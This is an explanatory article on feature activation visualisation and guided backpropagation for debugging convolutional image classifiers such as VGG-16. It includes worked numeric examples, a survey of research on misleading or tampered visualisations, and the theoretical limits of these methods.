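# Guided backpropagation and feature activation visualisation for debugging convolutional image classifiers

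## Convolutional classifiers and the questions a debugger asks

A convolutional neural network classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Training on a large collection of labelled images sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, and a finished network may have more than a hundred million of them. An engineer cannot tell from the weights why a classifier made a mistake, so researchers have devised ways to picture its inner workings. Feature activation visualisation is the family of methods that show what the parts of a network respond to. Guided backpropagation runs a modified calculation backwards through the network to produce a sharp picture of the parts of the image that are said to excite a chosen part of the network or a chosen class score. Engineers use both to look for faults,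 and some have used them to study images on which a tiny alteration changes the classifier's answer.

Most experiments in this field used images from ImageNet and networks from the VGG family. The competition version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Simonyan and Zisserman built the VGG networks at Oxford's Visual Geometry Group and described them in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). VGG-16, the most commonly used of these networks, has about 138 million weights in 16 layers.

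### From pixels to class scores

The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has an example small enough to follow by hand. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, with white stored as 1 and black as 0. A black bar four columns wide runs down the middle, so every row is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products, adds a constant (zero here) and writes the result into an output grid. The filter in this example is one row high and two columns wide, with weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts each pixel from the one on its left. The result is 0 over flat areas, 1 where white changes to black and −1 where black changes to white, so each row of the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. This output grid is called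 a feature map, and each number in it is a unit. Because the same two weights are used at every position, the filter detects the edge wherever it is in the image. A person chose the weights in this example, but in a real network training finds them. The same chapter gives a small example of this, in which a filter that started from random values, given only the image and the desired output, reached roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of correction.

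The ReLU, max(x, 0), then keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. This feature map no longer shows the black-to-white edge, and detecting it requires a second filter with the signs reversed. Real layers have many filters (64 in VGG's first layer, 512 in its last ones). Each filter in a later layer takes all the feature maps from the layer before it as input, so the network can combine edges into corners and corners into larger patterns.

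Many networks then shrink the feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. With windows two columns wide, the row 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0, 0, and the seventh column is dropped because it doesn't fill a window. If the black bar moves one pixel to the left, the 1 stays inside its window and the pooled row does not change. If it moves one pixel to the right, the pooled row becomes 0, 1, 0. Pooling therefore absorbs some small shifts but not others, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* demonstrates with a similar experiment. Slight changes to the smaller values in a window do not affect the output. VGG pools five times, over windows of two by two pixels.

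Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard recipe as a stack of such layers, with a few fully connected layers on top, in which every unit draws on all the units below. The last of these has one unit per class. Its raw outputs are the logits, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

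where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. The distinction looks fussy but has consequences for anyone making pictures. The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog logit rose or because the logits of all the other classes fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with logits for this reason, so that their pictures would concern the class in question and not its rivals.

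Depth changes how much of the image can affect a unit. In the toy example a first-layer unit depends on two neighbouring pixels. A second filter of the same width, laid over the first feature map, depends on three. The region of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

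$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions the window moves at each step. Every layer adds a little to the receptive field, and every stride greater than 1 multiplies what the later layers add. VGG's filters are three pixels wide, so two in a row cover 5 pixels and three cover 7. Its pooling layers have a stride of 2, which makes the field grow faster, to 6, 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels at the ends of VGG-16's five blocks. The input image is 224 pixels wide, so a unit near the top can depend on almost the whole picture. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Pixels near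 the centre have more routes through the network to the unit than pixels at the edge.

### Gradients and backpropagation

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel is the ratio of the change in the score to a small change in that pixel. In the toy example, the first pooled unit in the top row equals the second pixel minus the third, which is 1 − 0 = 1. Darkening the second pixel from 1 to 0.9 lowers the unit's value by 0.1, so the gradient there is +1. Lightening the third pixel from 0 to 0.1 also lowers the value by 0.1, so the gradient there is −1. The gradient is zero for the other 46 pixels.

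Nudging pixels one at a time would be hopeless for a real image, since a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has over 150,000 values. Backpropagation gets all the gradients in one sweep from the output back to the input, multiplying together the effect of each layer. For the toy unit the sweep starts with the number 1 and goes through three steps:

1. The pooling layer hands the 1 to the position that won the window and gives 0 to the loser.
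2. The ReLU passes the 1 on, because its input on the way forward was positive.
3. The filter multiplies the 1 by its own weights, 1 and −1, and delivers the results to the two pixels it covered.

At the other edge of the bar, the ReLU's input was −1. The backward signal stops there because a tiny change to the pixels at that edge would leave the unit's output at zero. Guided backpropagation changes only the ReLU step, using a rule given in a later section.

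Training measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, uses the same backpropagation procedure to compute the gradient of that error with respect to every weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. To explain a single image, Simonyan and colleagues held the weights fixed and backpropagated from a class logit to the pixels. Each pixel of a colour image has three gradients, one per colour channel, and they kept the one with the largest absolute value. A gradient map displays these values as an image.

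Their justification was that, close to a given image $I_0$, the logit behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

so the pixels with large weights are the ones that need to change least to move the score most. The approximation holds only near $I_0$. It gives no guarantee about large changes, such as painting over the object altogether, and "which pixels would move the score if I nudged them" is a narrower matter than "which pixels is this score based on". Much of the trouble with these pictures begins with people reading the one as the other.

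### Feature space, adversarial examples and unstable regions

A layer's activations, listed in order, can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and the space of these points is the layer's feature space. The last layer before VGG's logits has 4,096 units, so each image $x$ becomes a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, usually written $\phi(x)$. Each logit is a weighted sum of those 4,096 coordinates plus a constant. The points where two classes have equal logits form a flat sheet through feature space. The classifier's answer changes when an image's point crosses such a sheet, provided no third class scores higher there.

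An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term and treated the search for one as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find the smallest alteration $r$ to an image $x$, measured by its length $\|r\|_2$, such that the classifier assigns $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class while every pixel stays within its legal range. An unstable region is a part of feature space where a small change to the input moves the representation across a class boundary. An image can fall in such a region because its representation lies close to the boundary, or because the earlier layers turn a small change in the pixels into a large one in feature space. An engineer who measures only the distance to the boundary will miss the second case.

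*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are a by-product of poor training, since its theorem concerns two-class convolutional networks with random weights, before any training. For a given input, a single step along the gradient changes the predicted class with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights. For typical inputs, the length of this step is of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input vector and $d$ is how many numbers it contains. For a colour image of VGG's input size, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the step would be around 1/388 of the image vector's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

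The argument relies mainly on the gradient. With high probability, the network's output lies between $-a$ and $a$ for some constant $a$, and the answer flips when the output changes sign. The gradient at the input has length at least $C$ and changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$, so its length stays at least $2C/3$ there. Following the gradient over that distance therefore moves the output by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to carry it past zero. The proof requires a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU (the authors conjecture that the result extends to it). Training changes the weights a great deal, so the theorem does not settle how a trained VGG behaves, but it does mean that an adversarial example is weak evidence of mislabelled data or a bug in the code.

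### Three questions and five kinds of fault

People tend to treat a single visualisation of a network's internals as the answer to three separate questions: what a unit responds to, which parts of a given image led to the network's decision, and whether the model has a fault.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes the first two questions. It uses "feature visualisation" for finding what a network or part of it responds to, and "attribution" for finding which part of an example made the network activate as it did. It notes that the terminology is unsettled and that some work calls attribution "feature visualisation". The toy image shows how the answers can differ. The first filter responds to white-to-black edges, so a picture of such an edge describes it perfectly. But if a class's logit gives that filter's feature map zero weight, the edge contributes nothing to the class's score,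 even if the filter responds strongly and the picture is clear.

Suppose the edge does drive the decision. Whether that is a fault depends on what the label means. Relying on the edge is correct if the class is "vertical bar", but wrong if the class is "polar bear" and every polar bear in the training set happened to come from a photographer who framed pictures with a dark stripe. The network's internals are identical in the two cases, so no picture of them can distinguish the two without outside knowledge of the task. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) describes a well-known real instance, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. It also cautions that explanation methods of this kind relate inputs to outputs and do not establish causes.

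"Fault" also needs a definition. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, define a bug as "contamination in the learning and/or prediction pipeline" that leads to wrong predictions or to associations that cause errors. They sort bugs by where the defect lies: in the training data, in the model or in the inputs the model receives after training. Their tests covered four kinds of bug. A badly chosen architecture is a fifth kind, which Zeiler and Fergus had looked for earlier by visualising a network's first layers.

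| Fault | Example | What a picture would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bad architecture | First-layer filters too wide, moving in steps too coarse to keep fine detail | Units in a layer that carry muddled or distorted patterns across many images |
| Mislabelled data | One training label in ten is wrong | A difference between an image with the right label in training and the same image with the wrong one |
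| Spurious correlation (a pattern that predicts the label in training without being part of its meaning) | Every bird in the training set appears against blue sky | Emphasis on the sky instead of the bird |
| Corrupted weights | A coding error resets some layers to random values | A visible change once the weights change |
| Unfamiliar inputs | A classifier for handwritten digits receives photographs of clothing | A difference from the pictures that familiar inputs produce |

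The problems in the right-hand column require quite different evidence. An engineer who knows that sky is irrelevant to the label can see emphasis on it in a single picture. Detecting corrupted weights requires comparing two networks, and a method whose pictures barely depend on the weights will miss the corruption even if it outlines birds well. Mislabelled data is even harder to detect, because an engineer who had the correctly trained network for comparison would hardly need the picture.

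Adversarial examples do not fit the scheme well. The altered image is an input that would not normally occur, which suggests the last row of the table, but it is almost identical to a familiar one. The weakness lies in how the trained network's layers propagate small pixel changes to the class boundary, and it can exist even when nothing is wrong with the data, code or labels.

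## Finding what makes a unit respond

An engineer can find out what a unit responds to by looking at where it is active in one image, by collecting the images in a dataset that activate it most strongly, or by synthesising a new image that activates it even more. Much of what researchers believe about the insides of convolutional networks comes from such pictures. Researchers seldom dispute that the image activates the unit, but this doesn't show that the unit's role in the network is to detect the thing in the picture.

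### Activation maps and top-activating patches

The most direct way to visualise a feature map is to enlarge it to the size of the image and lay it over the image. For the black bar in the previous section, the overlay would be bright along the white-to-black edge and dark elsewhere. Maps from deeper layers are coarser. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) lists a spacing of 16 pixels between neighbouring units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so an image 224 pixels wide gives a map only 14 units across. A bright spot on that map shows roughly where the filter responded, but not what it responded to.

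A class activation map combines many feature maps into one picture. As Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), the method needs a network that averages each of its last feature maps to a single number just before the output layer. The map for class $c$ is then

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_k(u,v)$$

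where $A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(u,v)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects that feature map to the class. The average of $M_c$ over all positions equals the class's logit, apart from a constant, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions. VGG has fully connected layers where this method needs the average, so the formula does not apply to it.

The overlay of a single feature map doesn't show whether that map contributes to the output. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives an example from ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier, tracing a unit that detects animal ears back to an earlier layer. One feature map there was bright on the ears and another on the background, but only the first contributed to the ear unit.

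To find what makes a feature map respond, Zeiler and Fergus ran the ImageNet validation images through an eight-layer network and cropped the image patches that produced the map's nine strongest activations. They showed each patch beside a projection of its activation back to the pixels, made with their deconvnet (described in the next section). Nine patches are more informative than one because anything that varies among them is not necessary for a strong activation.

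The patches' common features are harder to interpret. If all nine patches show dogs on lawns, the filter may respond to dogs, to grass or to both. For one feature map in the fifth layer, Zeiler and Fergus found patches that seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind the objects. They checked projections of this kind by sliding a grey square across an image while recording the feature map's activity, which dropped sharply when the square covered the region in the projection.

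### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

Synthesis is meant to separate the cause of a response from its usual company, since the procedure adds only what raises the activation. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method, activation maximisation, in 2009. In its general form it looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit, $R(x)$ is a regulariser (a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target can also be a whole feature map or a class logit. The search runs as follows:

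1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it forward through the network and read off $a(x)$.
3. Backpropagate to the pixels to get the gradient of $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$.
4. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few hundred times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that activation maximisation resembles training, except that the weights stay frozen and the pixels change. The search finds a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different result. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search four times for one unit, each time from different noise, and got four versions of a vehicle's wheel.

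Without the regulariser, the result is mostly noise. The toy unit from the previous section shows part of the reason. Only two pixels affect it, so gradient ascent keeps brightening one and darkening the other, and leaves the starting noise everywhere else. In a deep network, every pooling layer and every stride greater than 1 also spreads the backward signal unevenly over neighbouring positions. *Feature Visualization* shows that this produces checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which build up in the image over hundreds of steps, but it says the full explanation is unknown.

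These patterns strongly excite the unit. Training shapes a network's responses to natural images but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely unconstrained, so an unrestricted search soon finds responses that no photograph would produce. The search for an adversarial example relies on the same lack of constraint. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artefacts resembling those in adversarial examples when its optimisation ran without safeguards.

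Mahendran and Vedaldi used three safeguards. The first keeps pixel values within a normal range. The second, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. With the setting they used, and up to a scaling constant, it is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{v,u,k} \big(x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k}\big)^2 + \big(x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k}\big)^2$$

with $v$ and $u$ for the row and column and $k$ for the colour channel. The third, jitter, shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still works when it moves. They also divided the activation by the largest value the unit reached on the ImageNet validation images, which let the same settings serve for every layer, and ran 300 steps.

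Each safeguard also affects the synthesised image, so a tidy result partly reflects the engineer's choice of $R$. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses real edges along with noise. An image generator trained on photographs gives the most realistic results, but nobody can tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### Edges, textures, parts and objects

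Both kinds of picture show the same broad progression through the layers. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and the third to text and to textures such as mesh. Feature maps in the fourth were more specific to classes, responding to dog faces or birds' legs, for example. The fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training data, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50.

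Mahendran and Vedaldi's synthesised images range from coloured edges and blobs in the first layer to intricate patterns in the last convolutional layers. Their complexity increases more gradually in VGG-16 than in a shallower VGG network. When they maximised class logits, the images contained recognisable parts of the object, such as the feathers of a black swan, but the parts were scattered. They took this as a sign that the network tolerates large changes in pose and layout.

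They also displayed the first filters in each layer instead of picking ones with an obvious meaning. Most of the patterns were complex and hard to name. The familiar examples of dog-face and wheel detectors are partly a product of selection, whereas an engineer who starts from a misclassified image cannot choose which units matter.

### Random directions and mixed units

Picturing one unit at a time assumes that single units are the natural parts of a layer. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by comparing two searches over a set $\mathcal{I}$ of images that the network had not trained on:

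$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Here $e_i$ selects only unit $i$ from the feature-space point $\phi(x)$, while $v$ is a random direction that mixes all the units. On handwritten digits, the top images for a single unit shared a feature such as a diagonal stroke or a rounded top, and so did the top images for a random direction. The same was true of AlexNet, an earlier classifier, on ImageNet photographs. The authors concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's whole feature space and that single units are no more meaningful than random directions.

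They judged the likeness by eye. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found single units interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports experience consistent with both findings, in which random directions often look meaningful but less often than units do. Images that score highest along any direction have representations that point partly the same way, and a useful feature space puts similar things close together, so the images will share visible traits even if training never singled out that direction. A coherent row of patches is therefore weak evidence about a unit until someone compares it with rows from random directions.

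Some units also respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* added a term to the objective that rewards differences between the images synthesised in a batch. For one feature map, the batch contained cats, foxes and cars. For another, a single synthesised image looked like the top of a dog's head, but the varied batch suggested that the feature map responded to fur texture in general. The dataset examples supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

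Researchers can apply the same methods to directions in feature space that they have chosen for a reason. *Probing the Probes* synthesised images for concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to examples of a concept such as "cat" or "pool table". The images matched the photographs that best fitted each vector, but they were largely alike for vectors obtained in two different ways. They can support the claim that a direction is related to cats, but they help little in choosing between two versions of that direction.

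### Networks built to give misleading pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether someone could change a unit's synthesised image without changing how the unit behaves on photographs. They worked with Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and built a small circuit around two existing units, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a separate six-layer network to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, including the half-finished images from the middle of the search. The new unit computes

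$$N = \max(0,\; x - kz) + \max(0,\; y + kz - k)$$

where $x$ is the doughnut activation, $y$ the feather activation, $z$ the detector's output and $k$ any number at least as large as $x$ and $y$.

When $x = 7$, $y = 3$ and $k = 100$, a photograph ($z = 1$) makes the first term max(0, −93) = 0 and the second 3, so the unit gives the feather response. A synthesised image ($z = 0$) makes the first term 7 and the second max(0, −97) = 0, so the unit gives the doughnut response. The search starts from noise, which the detector classes as synthetic, so the gradient flows only through the doughnut branch and the search produces a picture of a doughnut.

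The detector was right 99.49% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues gave every class unit in the last layer such a circuit, so that each showed the picture belonging to another class. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They also made units display the Mona Lisa by replacing the doughnut unit with a filter that contained a fixed image.

Their other method needs no detector. It uses the fact that synthesised images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. They added an extra filter to each unit, with a constant so negative that the filter's output is zero for every natural image. During synthesis, the activation grows large enough to outweigh the constant, and the extra filter then determines what the image looks like. All 512 feature maps in one layer of ResNet-50 then gave nearly identical images, with no change in accuracy. A less negative constant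 would corrupt the top-activating patches too.

Few developers would sabotage their own network in this way, and an auditor who knew of a particular trick could easily test for it. The demonstrations matter mainly for outside audits of companies that might have something to hide. They also show that a unit's response to synthesised images can be entirely separate from its response to photographs, which raises the question of whether this also happens in networks that nobody has tampered with.

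### How an ordinary network processes synthesised images

Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified Inception-V1 to synthesise ten images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. They reasoned that if a synthesised cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat. In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for different images. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

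The synthesised images' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the low-scoring layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Differences in the early layers might be harmless, since a picture can convey "cat" with unusual edges and colours, but the low scores extended into layers that earlier work had described as detecting parts of objects.

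Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the gap. When the two reference points were recomputed with photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, two such photographs of the same kind of object still resembled each other more than the synthesised images resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. However, the test counts every unit in a layer, whether or not it contributes to the class in question, so a low score could partly reflect missing backgrounds and other incidental content. The test also covers only one network and one method of synthesis.

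A visualisation could also pass the test and still mislead an engineer, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A synthesised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, but the engineer would still miss the spurious correlation.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

Better synthesis might fix these problems, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies even to a perfect search. A two-pixel example adapted from their proof shows the difficulty. Let each pixel run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and take two units:

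$$f_A = 0.99\,x_1 - 0.01\,x_2 + 0.01 \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.01\,x_1 - 0.99\,x_2 + 0.99$$

The units $f_A$ and $f_B$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed, so they share the same most and least activating images. But if both pixels are white, $f_A$ is 0.99 and $f_B$ is 0.01. In effect, $f_A$ detects a white first pixel and $f_B$ detects a black second pixel, which the image of a white-to-black edge doesn't show.

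The theorem generalises this. It grants the user the exact images that maximise and minimise a function $f$, along with the two values reached there, written together as $\Phi(f)$. The inputs lie in a box with sides from 0 to 1, and $f$ takes values between 0 and 1. The user may apply any rule $D$ to turn this information into a prediction for every possible input. For black-box functions, and for several narrower classes including neural networks, every $f$ has a counterpart $f'$ in the same class with the same extremes, for which

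$$\sup_x \big| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \big| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

A user who ignores the pictures and always guesses the midpoint between the two extreme values never does worse than the right-hand side, so in the worst case the pictures do not improve the guess. The table gives the results for the function classes that Geirhos and colleagues considered.

| What the user already knows about the function | Can the extremes predict its value at a new input? | Can they tell whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
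|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its error | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces, like a ReLU network) | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
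| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" in the table means that no rule can guarantee a good prediction. Some affine functions with several inputs can still be read off exactly, and for convex functions the unavoidable error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The standard is strict, because one badly predicted input anywhere in the box counts as failure, and nearly all of the box is noise that no camera would record. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how often training produces the troublesome functions. In earlier experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw synthesised images could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited a unit strongly, although natural examples helped them more. Geirhos and colleagues reply that those photographs came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, which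 makes the task easier, and that a viewer cannot know in advance for which units the same guesswork will work.

Under their theory, units closer to affine should be easier to interpret, and they found some support for this among 84 units of Inception-V1. People had tended to interpret a unit more successfully when the gradient's direction changed less in the first steps of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship. They recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside examples from the dataset.

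### Matching real images and conditioning on a class

Newer methods change the objective of the search. Görgün and colleagues adjust the synthesised image until its activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The references are photographs of a class or the patches that most excite a unit. The method sorts the values in each feature map for the synthesised and reference images and penalises differences between the sorted lists. A pattern repeated all over the image produces too many high values, so the penalty removes it. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit, to keep unrelated content such as grass out of an image of a bird's beak.

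VITAL does much better than the earlier methods on the measures its paper used. When images for ResNet-50's classes were synthesised with the Fourier-based technique from *Feature Visualization*, the network assigned only 21.3% of them to the intended class. The figure was 29.43% for MACO, a 2023 refinement, and 99.9% for VITAL. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL's images were much closer to the true class than their descriptions of images from the other methods. But VITAL's images depend on the reference photographs. If the photographs of a class share an irrelevant background that the network uses, the image should include it, which helps with debugging. A stimulus that excites the unit but never occurs in the references is unlikely to appear.

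Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, deal with units that respond to several things by asking what a unit responds to within a particular class. Their search maximises

$$\big(s(x,c) + \epsilon\big)\,\big(a_n(x) + \gamma S_c(x)\big)$$

where $a_n$ is the unit's activation, $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, keeps the class from drowning out the unit. The term $s(x,c)$ measures how well the image fits a text prompt for the class according to CLIP, a separate network trained on 400 million pairs of images and sentences from the web, and $\epsilon$ is a small adjustment for mismatches between CLIP and the classifier. For one unit in ResNet-18, conditioning on different classes gave separate pictures of long diagonal lines, round holes and animal faces.

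Eight computer-vision practitioners, asked which picture was easiest to understand, chose this method's images 80% of the time and standard synthesised images 3.75% of the time. Among 20 members of the public, the figures were 42.7% and 17.42%. These figures measure ease of understanding, not accuracy, and two of the three terms in the objective favour pictures of the class regardless of what the unit detects. CLIP's associations can also add unrelated content. For example, a prompt containing the words "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump" could put Donald Trump's face next to the instrument. Ju and colleagues reduce the problem by masking the parts of the image where the unit is inactive.

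They also tested whether the units they had chosen affected the classifier's errors. For a set of misclassified images, they computed small changes to the last layer's activations that would correct the answers, and ranked the units by how often their activations needed changing. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training waterbirds appear against water, they looked at the pictures for 30 of the 2,048 units and selected six that seemed to show water or forest. Retraining the output layer to rely less on those six raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 66.04% to 68.38%, while average accuracy fell from 91.73% to 91.35%. A competing method that used an extra dataset of labelled concepts reached 83.64% on the worst combination, so either the six units accounted for only part of the problem or the edit was too weak to remove their influence.

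On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the pictures revealed a unit that responded to a watermark in the photographs of sweet peas. Editing three selected units raised accuracy on the network's worst class from 33.33% to 58.33%. Two standard ways of giving difficult classes more weight in training left that accuracy at 33.33%. Neither method targets individual units, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the pictures and how much from the edit.

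## The guided backpropagation rule

Zeiler and Fergus produced the projections beside their image patches with the deconvnet, one of three ways to send a signal from a unit or logit back to the pixels. The other two are ordinary backpropagation, which produces the gradient map (often called a saliency map), and guided backpropagation. Each method starts from one image and gives one number for every pixel and colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet reverses convolution and max-pooling exactly as backpropagation does. Guided backpropagation does the same, so the three methods differ only at the ReLUs. In a purely linear network, all three would give the same picture, as Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) note in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

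### Three ways back through a ReLU

Let $y$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward, and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The signal $T$ that continues downwards is

$$T_{\text{gradient}} = R\cdot\mathbb{1}[y>0] \qquad T_{\text{deconvnet}} = R\cdot\mathbb{1}[R>0] \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = R\cdot\mathbb{1}[y>0]\cdot\mathbb{1}[R>0]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. There are four possible combinations of signs:

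| Forward input $y$ | Signal from above $R$ | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary backpropagation also uses the condition $y>0$, since a unit that is switched off cannot affect the score. A negative $R$ means that raising the unit would lower the score. The condition $R>0$, which blocks these negative signals, comes from Zeiler and Fergus. They thought of the backward pass as rebuilding each layer's feature maps, which are never negative after a ReLU. They also tried $y>0$ in place of $R>0$ and found the pictures "significantly less clear".

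Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. They applied both conditions together to exclude units that reduce the activation of the unit under study. The method is called "guided" because the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to ordinary backpropagation.

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation do not compute true gradients, and Springenberg and colleagues describe both results as "imputed" versions of the gradient. A gradient map can be checked by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the score changes, but a guided map cannot, because its values do not predict that change. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, compared eight ways of running a network in reverse and concluded that only the gradient has an immediate interpretation.

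### A worked example with two pixels

A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how much the three results can differ. It takes an image of two pixels with values (2, 1) and has three hidden filters, each followed by a ReLU, and two output classes.

| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Input to the ReLU, $y$ | 2 | 1 | −1 |
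| Output of the ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in the logit of class 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Weight in the logit of class 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The logit of class 1 is 1×2 − 2×1 + 3×0 = 0, and that of class 2 is 2×2 − 1×1 + 1×0 = 3, so the network predicts class 2. To explain class 1, the backward pass starts with a 1 at the class 1 logit, so the signals reaching the three ReLUs are the output weights for class 1, (1, −2, 3).

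- The gradient keeps the signals of A and B, whose inputs were positive. Multiplying by the filters gives 1×(1, 0) − 2×(0, 1) = (1, −2).
- The deconvnet keeps the positive signals, those of A and C, and gives 1×(1, 0) + 3×(−1, 1) = (−2, 3).
- Guided backpropagation keeps only A, which meets both conditions, and gives (1, 0).

The same steps for class 2 complete the comparison:

| | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation | Guided, scaled so the largest value is 1 |
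|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, −2) | (−2, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Class 2 | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

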